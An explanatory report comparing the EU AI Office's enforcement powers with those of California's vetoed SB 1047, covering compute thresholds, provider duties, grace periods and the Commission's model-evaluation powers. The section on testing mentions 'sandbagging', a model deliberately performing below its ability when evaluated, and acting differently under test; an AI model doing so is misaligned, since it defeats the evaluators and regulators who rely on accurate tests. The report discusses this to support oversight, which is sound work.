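# Enforcement powers of the EU AI Office and of California's vetoed SB 1047

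## The two laws, the duties they set and who enforces them

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists on its help site for the Act. Most of the text concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider" under the Act, wherever it is based. Providers have had duties under this chapter since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

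SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It was much narrower than the AI Act, dealing with the largest models and with catastrophic harm. The State Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their actual use, and could give the public a false sense of security.

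SB 1047 was vetoed, so its enforcement powers were never used. It remains a useful comparison because its drafters had the same handful of companies in mind as the EU's lawmakers, but would have given the state a quite different way of dealing with them.

### Which models each law covers

Both laws sort models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, usually measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Computation is a stand-in for capability because a company can count it and predict the total before training ends, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

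The AI Act sets basic duties for every general-purpose model and adds more for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model falls into this second group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text as of July 2026). To contest the presumption, a provider must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its size, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

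The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 for the upper tier if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, lists test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If a provider doesn't, the Commission may still designate the model under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its site.

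SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which were models trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and for which that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, created a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Many lesser modifications produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to these derivatives.

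SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to reset both computation thresholds by regulation, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the changes. The agency would have had no authority over the $100 million condition, which would only have risen with inflation. Unlike the Commission, the agency could not have designated an individual model that it was worried about.

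On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its training runs that made clearer how much the choice of number matters. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. One commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, reads Kaplan's "most" as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

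Had Newsom signed SB 1047, its threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations until the end of 2026, and the bill would not have covered most of the year's new models from one of the leading companies. Newsom's objection to using size as the measure now looks fairly sound. The agency could have lowered the computation threshold from 2027, but the bill's separate condition that training cost more than $100 million would have limited the effect. The Commission, relying on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of a model trained with 10^25 operations in the tens of millions of euros. At those prices, a training run would pass $100 million between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and that point rises as computing gets cheaper.

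The EU threshold holds up better, though Kaplan gave only an upper limit, not a figure for each model, so his statement does not establish that every Claude model exceeds 10^25. A model could use a fifth of the computation in SB 1047's threshold and still be covered by the EU's presumption. If training keeps getting more efficient, some very capable models will probably fall below 10^25 as well. The Commission would then have to designate them one by one or change the threshold, which Article 51 lets it do through secondary legislation. By May 2026 it was reviewing the threshold, according to its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its stated aim is to keep identifying the most advanced models, which could equally be a reason to raise the threshold or to lower it.

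### What the AI Act requires of providers

The lower tier of duties is mostly about paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
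- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission when it exercises its powers. They are exempt from the first two duties if they publicly release a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. This exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

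Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it is stored on from intruders.

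The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely through the products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission gives two examples from the Act's preamble: models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that their makers can no longer control.

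Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain afterwards. The preamble gives a little guidance on timing: *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's edition, calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", then assessing it continuously throughout its lifecycle. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own.

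### The Code of Practice

Most of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other means.

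The safety chapter goes further than Article 55 on the decision to release a model, which matters a great deal for enforcement. The non-profit ALLAI, in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, both describe a process in which a signatory judges before deployment whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, then decides whether to proceed, and mitigates the risks if they are not. In the chapter itself, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories commit to go ahead with development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

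That comes close to a promise not to release a dangerous model, but the provider writes and applies the criteria for what is acceptable, in its own risk framework. The Code is also not law. A signatory that breaks its commitment loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with Article 55, but the Commission would still have to establish that it had breached the article. Even following the Code faithfully creates no legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Commission's answers, written while the Code was still in draft.

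As of September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller firms with no model close to the upper tier. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must prove by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is the most prominent absentee, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and no leading Chinese developer is on the list either. Not signing does not release a company from Article 55. Christoph points out that under the Commission's guidelines non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail.

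### What SB 1047 would have required of developers

The California duties, in section 22603 of the bill, began earlier in a model's life. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. It also had to carry out the protocol as written, which turned the company's own promises into legal obligations.

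Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm" and keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It would have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, signed statements of compliance and incident reports within 72 hours.

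"Critical harm" was the hinge of the whole bill, and the California Legislature defined it tightly. The term covered four kinds of harm that a covered model or its derivative caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
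- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a human had done it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Three exclusions further narrowed SB 1047's definition of critical harm. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, if other software did the damage and the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do it, or if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled it. Large-scale discrimination or political manipulation, which the EU can treat as a systemic risk, would hardly ever have qualified.

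### A ban on release against a duty to mitigate

Section 22603(c) of SB 1047 has no counterpart in the AI Act. It would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public or to customers "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not have used such a model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company that used the model to work on its own software would therefore have broken the law even if it never released the model.

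Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and it adds filters that stop most but not all attempts in testing. Under SB 1047, releasing the model would have been illegal if the remaining risk was unreasonable, even if the developer had tested thoroughly and tried sincerely to reduce it. Under Article 55, the provider must assess and mitigate the risk, and it has taken visible steps to do both. The Commission would have to argue that the mitigation was inadequate under the article, which sets no level of risk at which a provider must stop. A signatory of the Code, however, would have to stop if the risk was unacceptable under the signatory's own criteria.

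The Commission could still reasonably argue that mitigating a grave risk means reducing it to a tolerable level, and that a provider must hold a model back if no safeguard achieves this. The Code supports this reading because it makes release depend on acceptable risk, and the Commission has endorsed it as an adequate route to compliance. But the argument rests on what a general duty implies, and a provider with good lawyers would contest it, whereas California's bill stated the prohibition in its text.

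The prohibition was also vague, because the bill did not define "unreasonable". For the related duty of reasonable care, the bill listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of others developing similarly powerful models. The last factor could have worked against safety if the whole industry was careless. None of the factors was conclusive, and the legislature left judges to work out what the standard meant case by case.

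### An office that decides and a lawyer who must persuade

An administrative body enforces the AI Act. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act treats references to the office as references to the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The office's staff investigate, and the Commission then decides whether a provider has broken the rules and what measures to impose, including fines. It can do this without a judge's permission. A provider that disagrees must challenge the decision in the EU courts in Luxembourg, and filing a challenge does not by itself suspend the decision.

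The Commission has worked this way for decades in competition law. Christoph sees this as an advantage over the EU's data protection rules, which are enforced by 27 national authorities that vary in resources and willingness to act. He also doubts that the office has enough staff. The unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and he cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

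Under SB 1047, the Attorney General, California's chief law officer, could bring a civil action for a violation, and the courts would decide it. The Attorney General could ask for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), penalties, damages and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency could make rules and issue guidance but could not bring cases. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could go to court for protection, but the bill gave the general public no right to sue.

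Under this arrangement, the Attorney General would have had to prove to a judge, against well-funded opposition and expert witnesses, that a model posed an unreasonable risk of a harm that in most cases had not yet happened. A judge with no stake in the investigation guards against mistaken or political intervention, and the Commission's procedure has no equivalent until after the Commission has decided. But a developer who disagreed with the Attorney General about the risk could have kept its model on sale until a court ordered otherwise.

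## When the powers begin and how older models are treated

The EU AI Act and SB 1047 both left a gap between when a company's duties began and when an enforcer could fine it for neglecting them. The EU also gave companies extra time to comply for models that were already on sale. SB 1047 gave no such extension, but it tied many duties to stages, such as the start of training, that an existing model would already have passed.

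### The EU's three dates

Article 113 of the AI Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but the chapter on general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025. The fines for providers of those models, in Article 101, start on the general date, according to the current wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and demand changes also start on the general date because they are in another chapter. For a year, providers therefore had binding duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission could already decide which models belonged in the upper tier, however, because that power is in the chapter that started early, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

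Article 111(3) sets the third date, 2 August 2027, by which providers must bring general-purpose models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. The deadline depends on the model's first release in the EU, so a model that went on sale in the United States in July 2025 and reached Europe in September gets no extra time. Under the guidelines, release can mean a download, access through a programming interface, a chatbot built on the model, or internal use that is essential to a service for others.

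The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers began, did not change these dates. The final text on EUR-Lex rewrites Article 111(2), on high-risk AI systems such as hiring software, and adds a paragraph on products that generate synthetic images, sound or text. In Article 113, it moves the dates for high-risk systems and sets dates for new prohibitions. It does not change Article 111(3) or the early start of the model chapter. The law firm Steptoe draws the same conclusion in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

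In mid-2025, member states and EU institutions were discussing whether to postpone the model rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025). Lawmakers eventually delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, as stated in recital 40 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those reasons applied less to general-purpose models, which already had a Code of Practice and have the Commission as their only enforcer.

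### What the grace period covers

The extra time applies only to older models, so a company that has one gets no extra time for its newer models. On the Commission's reading, the provider of an older model does not need to have the documentation, copyright policy or training summary required by Article 53 until August 2027. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider can also wait until then to do the testing and mitigation required by Article 55.

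Products built on an older model have no such protection. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as using AI to detect employees' emotions at work, apply to every AI system regardless of its age, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Since 2 August 2026, companies offering chatbots have also had to tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini on WSGR Data Advisor. The AI Office supervises such products when the same company makes both the product and the model. Data protection and copyright law apply throughout.

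Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of older models do not have to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, to meet the 2027 deadline if they cannot undo past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), interprets this as relief only where retraining is not feasible.

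The relief concerns training data and copyright and does not reduce the obligations in Article 55. A provider can test and secure an old model at any time, so any older model with systemic risk still on the market in August 2027 will need the full set of safety measures.

### When an update makes a new model

Companies usually update a model within two years, so the value of the grace period depends on whether it still applies after an update. Under the guidelines it does, because Article 111(3) covers an older model throughout its lifecycle. The lifecycle begins with the "large pre-training run", the main round of training on a large amount of data that gives the model its general capabilities, and includes anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release.

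The provider's own updates therefore share the grace period. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) finds good grounds for this argument, except where the update involves a new large pre-training run. The firm also notes that earlier working documents would have treated an update as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original training computation, even if the original provider made it. The final guidelines apply that test only to updates made by other companies.

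This leaves a sizeable gap, because developers now get much of a model's ability from training after the pre-training run. A provider could take a model it released in spring 2025, train it for another year to write software and operate computers, and sell the result under a new name. Under the guidelines' wording, it would still count as an older model until August 2027, no matter how much more capable it had become.

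There are decent arguments for a stricter reading. The Act's preamble says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", and it does not limit this to modifications by outsiders. Under the EU's general guide to product law, a product with important changes may count as new. OpenAI itself, in *A primer on the EU AI Act*, singled out existing systems "that have not been subject to a substantial modification", a condition that does not appear in Article 111(3).

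But lawmakers did write a condition of that kind into the neighbouring paragraph, Article 111(2), under which a high-risk system loses its grace period if its design changes significantly. When they revised that paragraph in 2026, they still added nothing similar for models, and a court could well treat the omission as deliberate. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines' reading, and it would have trouble fining a provider for relying on them.

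A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is additional training that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, the guidelines instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach these levels.

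It is less clear whether such a company inherits the grace period. Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons argued that every version of an older model should inherit it, because a company cannot sensibly document its changes to a model's architecture if the original provider has not yet had to describe that architecture. Clifford Chance thinks the rules should apply immediately to a third party that significantly changes an older model after August 2025, though it expects practical difficulties.

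The second view seems better, since the modified version has a new provider and a new release date. The guidelines also limit the new provider's paperwork to the modification, which answers most of the objection. But they don't apply the same limit to Article 55, so a company that heavily modifies an older model with systemic risk would have to assess the result in full, perhaps without any earlier assessment from the original provider.

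### Whether the AI Office can act on an older model now

The Act does not specify whether the Commission can use its powers on an older model before August 2027. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggest it cannot, since they state that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models. A post on LexBlog also describes the rules as enforceable for existing models only from that month. On this view, a request for information under Article 91 would serve little purpose, because such requests exist to check compliance and the provider has nothing to comply with yet. The grace period also postpones Article 53, which contains the duty to cooperate with the Commission.

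The contrary argument rests on the wording of Article 111(3), which postpones providers' obligations but does not mention the Commission's powers. Those powers have applied since August 2026, with no exception for older models. The article also requires providers to "take the necessary steps" by the deadline, so the Commission might reasonably ask about their progress.

Some of the powers also depend more on the danger a model poses than on a breach of the rules. Article 92 allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk, and Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It would be odd if the Commission had to ignore strong evidence that a widely used model was helping people make weapons just because the model was released in July 2025.

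The first argument is stronger for ordinary documents, and the Commission would contradict its own guidance if it demanded them early. The Commission has a respectable case for acting early when the risk is grave, but a provider could refuse and fight any resulting fine, and the litigation might well outlast the grace period. The Commission can still ask informally, and it can formally question the same company about a newer model with the same safeguards. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that providers work out which of their models are already open to enforcement and document their reasoning.

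### Conduct in the year without enforcement

A provider that broke the rules between August 2025 and August 2026, and was still breaking them when the powers began, can be fined. In its guidelines, the European Commission promises to enforce the rules with fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". During the first year, the AI Office would regard signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

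It is harder to say whether the Commission could fine a provider for a breach that ended before Article 101 took effect. Suppose that by January 2026 a provider had notified the Commission of an upper-tier model, but four months late. The duty was binding when the provider missed the deadline, and Article 101 does not expressly limit fines to later infringements. However, Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the offence, a principle that EU courts extend to competition fines. Lawmakers also deliberately delayed Article 101 by a year.

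The provider probably has the stronger argument, and the guidelines' focus on who was compliant "on that date" supports it. If a breach continued past August 2026, it is unsettled whether the earlier months count towards its duration, which is one of the factors in setting a fine. Either way, the Commission could use conduct from that year as evidence, for example to show that a provider knew about a problem and did not fix it.

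### SB 1047's dates

If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, under California's usual rule for new laws. The bill postponed yearly outside audits and the main civil penalties for developers until 1 January 2026, but it did not postpone injunctions or damages. During 2025, the Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to block a dangerous release but could not have collected those penalties. The Commission could neither seek to block a release nor collect penalties during the year it waited for its own enforcement powers.

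The other duties depended on what the developer was about to do. A company planning to start training a covered model in March 2025 would first have had to meet the pre-training duties, including the safety and security protocol. A company that had started training in November 2024 would, on a plain reading, not have had to meet those duties, because they applied "before beginning to initially train" the model. But if it released the model in March 2025, it would still have had to carry out the risk assessment and put safeguards in place beforehand.

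The bill had no clause exempting models already on sale, and several of its duties would have reached them:

- The ban on unreasonable risk covered using a model or making it available. Continuing to sell one in 2025 would have been new conduct, so the ban would not have been retroactive.
- The developer had to file a signed statement of compliance every year for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use.
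- The duties to report safety incidents and commission yearly audits did not depend on when the model came out.
- The assessment and safeguards were due before the developer made any "covered model derivative" available. That term included fine-tuned versions, copies combined with other software and even unmodified copies, so a developer could hardly have updated or redistributed an old model without triggering them.

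These provisions did not fit older models well. The yearly statement had to report the result of the pre-release assessment and whether the protocol might be insufficient, but an older model might have had neither an assessment nor a protocol. A developer could have argued that the legislature never had its model in mind. The Attorney General could have answered that the developer should do the missing assessment if it wanted to keep selling the model. The Attorney General's position fits the bill's purpose better, but the text does not settle the matter.

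At first the dispute would have mattered little, because few models, if any, had taken more than 10^26 operations to train by January 2025. It could have become important once the Government Operations Agency reset the threshold, because the bill defined a covered model by how a company had trained it, regardless of its release date. A lower threshold could therefore have covered models that had been on sale for years, if they also met the cost condition.

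### Three models on the EU calendar

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fall into the three periods.

| Model | Release | When its provider's duties apply | When the Commission can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027; earlier action on risk is disputed |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | From release | From 2 August 2026 |
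| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | From release, with some duties earlier | Already in force at release |

Meta reported that it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Meta has until August 2027 to comply, although anyone can still download the model. If another company trained it further with more than a third of the original compute, about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and released the result in the EU today, that company would probably have to comply immediately. SB 1047 would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B under its initial threshold.

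GPT-5 was released five days too late for the grace period. *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* recounts that Maximilian Henning of Euractiv reported that same month that the model appeared to lack the required summary of training content. If OpenAI had published a proper summary by July 2026, the Commission would have struggled to fine it for the delay. If the summary was still missing on 2 August 2026, the Commission could fine OpenAI for the breach from that date. This assumes that GPT-5 counts as a new model under the guidelines. If OpenAI built it on the pre-training run of a model it was already selling in the EU, it could claim the grace period's extra two years.

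That question does not affect the grace period for Claude Fable 5.2 if its pre-training run belongs to another model first released in 2026, because both models were released after August 2025. Anthropic has owed the full set of duties from the start, and the Commission could enforce them on the day of release.

Going by release dates, the grace period now covers very little use of frontier models. The leading public models of December 2026 all came out well after August 2025, and people who want the strongest model have mostly moved on from those of early 2025. The use still covered is mainly of older versions that businesses have built into their products and of open models such as Llama. Companies do not publish the figures needed for a precise estimate, and they seldom disclose which pre-training run a new release is based on. If some current models are based on runs from before August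 2025, the grace period covers more use than release dates suggest.

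## How each enforcer would learn that a model is dangerous

To restrict a model, an enforcer has to show that the model is dangerous or that its developer has broken the rules, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and then examine the model itself. SB 1047 would have relied much more on what developers, their auditors and their employees disclosed.

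### What the AI Office receives without asking

The Act requires providers to tell the AI Office when a model crosses the upper-tier threshold and when a serious incident happens. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise much more. Under the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must settle its risk framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the office the full text within five business days. By the time of release, it must also deliver a "Model Report" containing the results of all relevant tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a comparison of the model's risks when its safeguards are on and when testers draw out its full abilities.

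The report can arrive on the day of release, so the office has no guaranteed time to read it before the public gets the model. If the office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. In the interim version, the signatory must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, but it can leave out the detailed test results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the office sees those results.

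Providers that have not signed, such as Meta, have made no such promises, so the office has to ask them.

### Dialogues and formal requests

The AI Office usually starts by asking providers for information informally. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since August 2025 and calls these "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It planned to continue the dialogues after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient. The Act also allows, but does not require, the office to open a "structured dialogue" before it demands documents or access to a model. In that dialogue, it can ask about a company's internal testing and safeguards.

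Talking with a provider is faster than litigation, and the provider may be more open with engineers than with lawyers. But the provider largely decides how much to disclose, and the Act has no specific fine for a vague answer.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains responsible for any answers its lawyers send on its behalf.

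The Commission can learn from documents only what the provider found out. If a company never tested whether its model could help someone break into a power grid, it has no result to hand over. Failing to run the test may itself breach Article 55, but that breach would not show how dangerous the model is.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office a second source of expertise. The Commission appoints up to 60 members for two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the upper tier. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

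The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members to back an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, demand changes or close the alert. The two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the office can restart them by asking for more evidence. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Only the members working on that task may see the provider's answer.

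A majority of the full panel is a strict requirement for an alert that only starts an inquiry. The European Commission justified it by the possible consequences for the provider, which seems overcautious because the AI Office can close a weak alert. The requirement matters less than it otherwise would because the Commission can also open an inquiry without an alert.

Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office. They may notice problems early, but they often depend on the provider for their whole business. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, pointed this out in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) and asked for a rule keeping complainants' identities confidential by default. The Commission's final rules do not expressly include one.

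### Testing the model

The Commission's strongest investigative power is to evaluate a model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows this on two grounds, and the AI Office must consult the AI Board before using either. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk. The second ground requires neither a suspected breach nor an earlier request for documents, so in an urgent case the Commission could begin by testing the model.

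The details are in the procedural regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers began. Article 2 says that the Commission must specify by decision how the provider is to give access and by when. The decision can set minimum speeds and capacity, which matters because a serious evaluation may involve many thousands of automated queries. The access may include:

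- an application programming interface (API), through which evaluators send the model questions much as a paying customer would;
- the model's weights, which would let evaluators study its internal workings or retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards;
- the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running;
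- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation.

Deep access matters because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. METR warned that its set-up could not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability. Evaluators who see only a model's answers are unlikely to notice this.

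The institute also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to a version of the model without safeguards, and enough time to test it. The final text mentions neither. The Commission can probably demand such a version anyway, since the regulation allows "internal access" and evaluators need that version to measure what the model could do if its filters failed. The regulation lets the Commission decide how long each evaluation lasts, so the time available will probably depend on what a small office can manage.

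### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Articles 3 and 4 of the procedural regulation, it normally chooses them through a public call for applications. It can also keep a standing list of experts and choose from it later without another call. Alternatively, it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules.

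When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The European Medicines Agency is stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute, it excludes experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years.

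The institute accepted that AI has too few qualified evaluators for such a rule to work yet, and proposed phasing in tighter limits from August 2028. It also asked for a 12-month ban on experts joining a provider after an evaluation. The Commission did not adopt the ban, although the prospect of a well-paid job could influence an expert as much as a past job.

### The industry's objections and the final text

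CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies in Brussels, objected to much of the draft that the Commission published in March 2026. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), it called the access in the draft "unlimited" and "clearly disproportionate". It wanted any access to be a last resort and API access to be the preferred method, because weights and source code are among a company's most valuable secrets.

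The Commission changed several provisions before adopting the regulation in July. Two summaries record much of the earlier wording: PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Among the kinds of access the Commission may demand | The same, but the Commission may also demand more |
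| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to "disable" them |
| Expert's past contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Expert's declaration of interest | None | Mandatory |
| Provider's view of the expert | No formal procedure | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Method of sharing real-time data | Commission decides | Commission decides, and may first invite proposals |

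CCIA Europe won few concessions on access. The final text says that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but also that it can go beyond employee-level access. The association argued that this exceeded Article 92, and a provider could make the same argument in court. The provider would have some difficulty, because the article itself allows "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which is open-ended. The association has a stronger argument under Article 78 of the Act, which lets authorities request only data that they strictly need. The Commission would have to explain why customer-style access was not enough in the particular case, which it usually could if it were investigating sandbagging or hidden abilities.

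The dispute over logging is more evenly balanced. The Future of Life Institute supported the power to switch it off, because a provider that could watch the Commission's tests could adjust its model to pass them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are a basic security measure, and that disabling them could conflict with the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect the model. If someone stole the weights during an evaluation, the theft could be much harder to trace without logs.

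Both are right, but about different records. Evaluators need to keep the content of their tests secret, while security staff need to know who connected to the system and what they copied. The regulation allows the Commission to demand only what is "necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process", so it could leave access logs running, though nothing obliges it to. CCIA Europe suggested a similar approach, a controlled environment where logging continues without exposing the tests.

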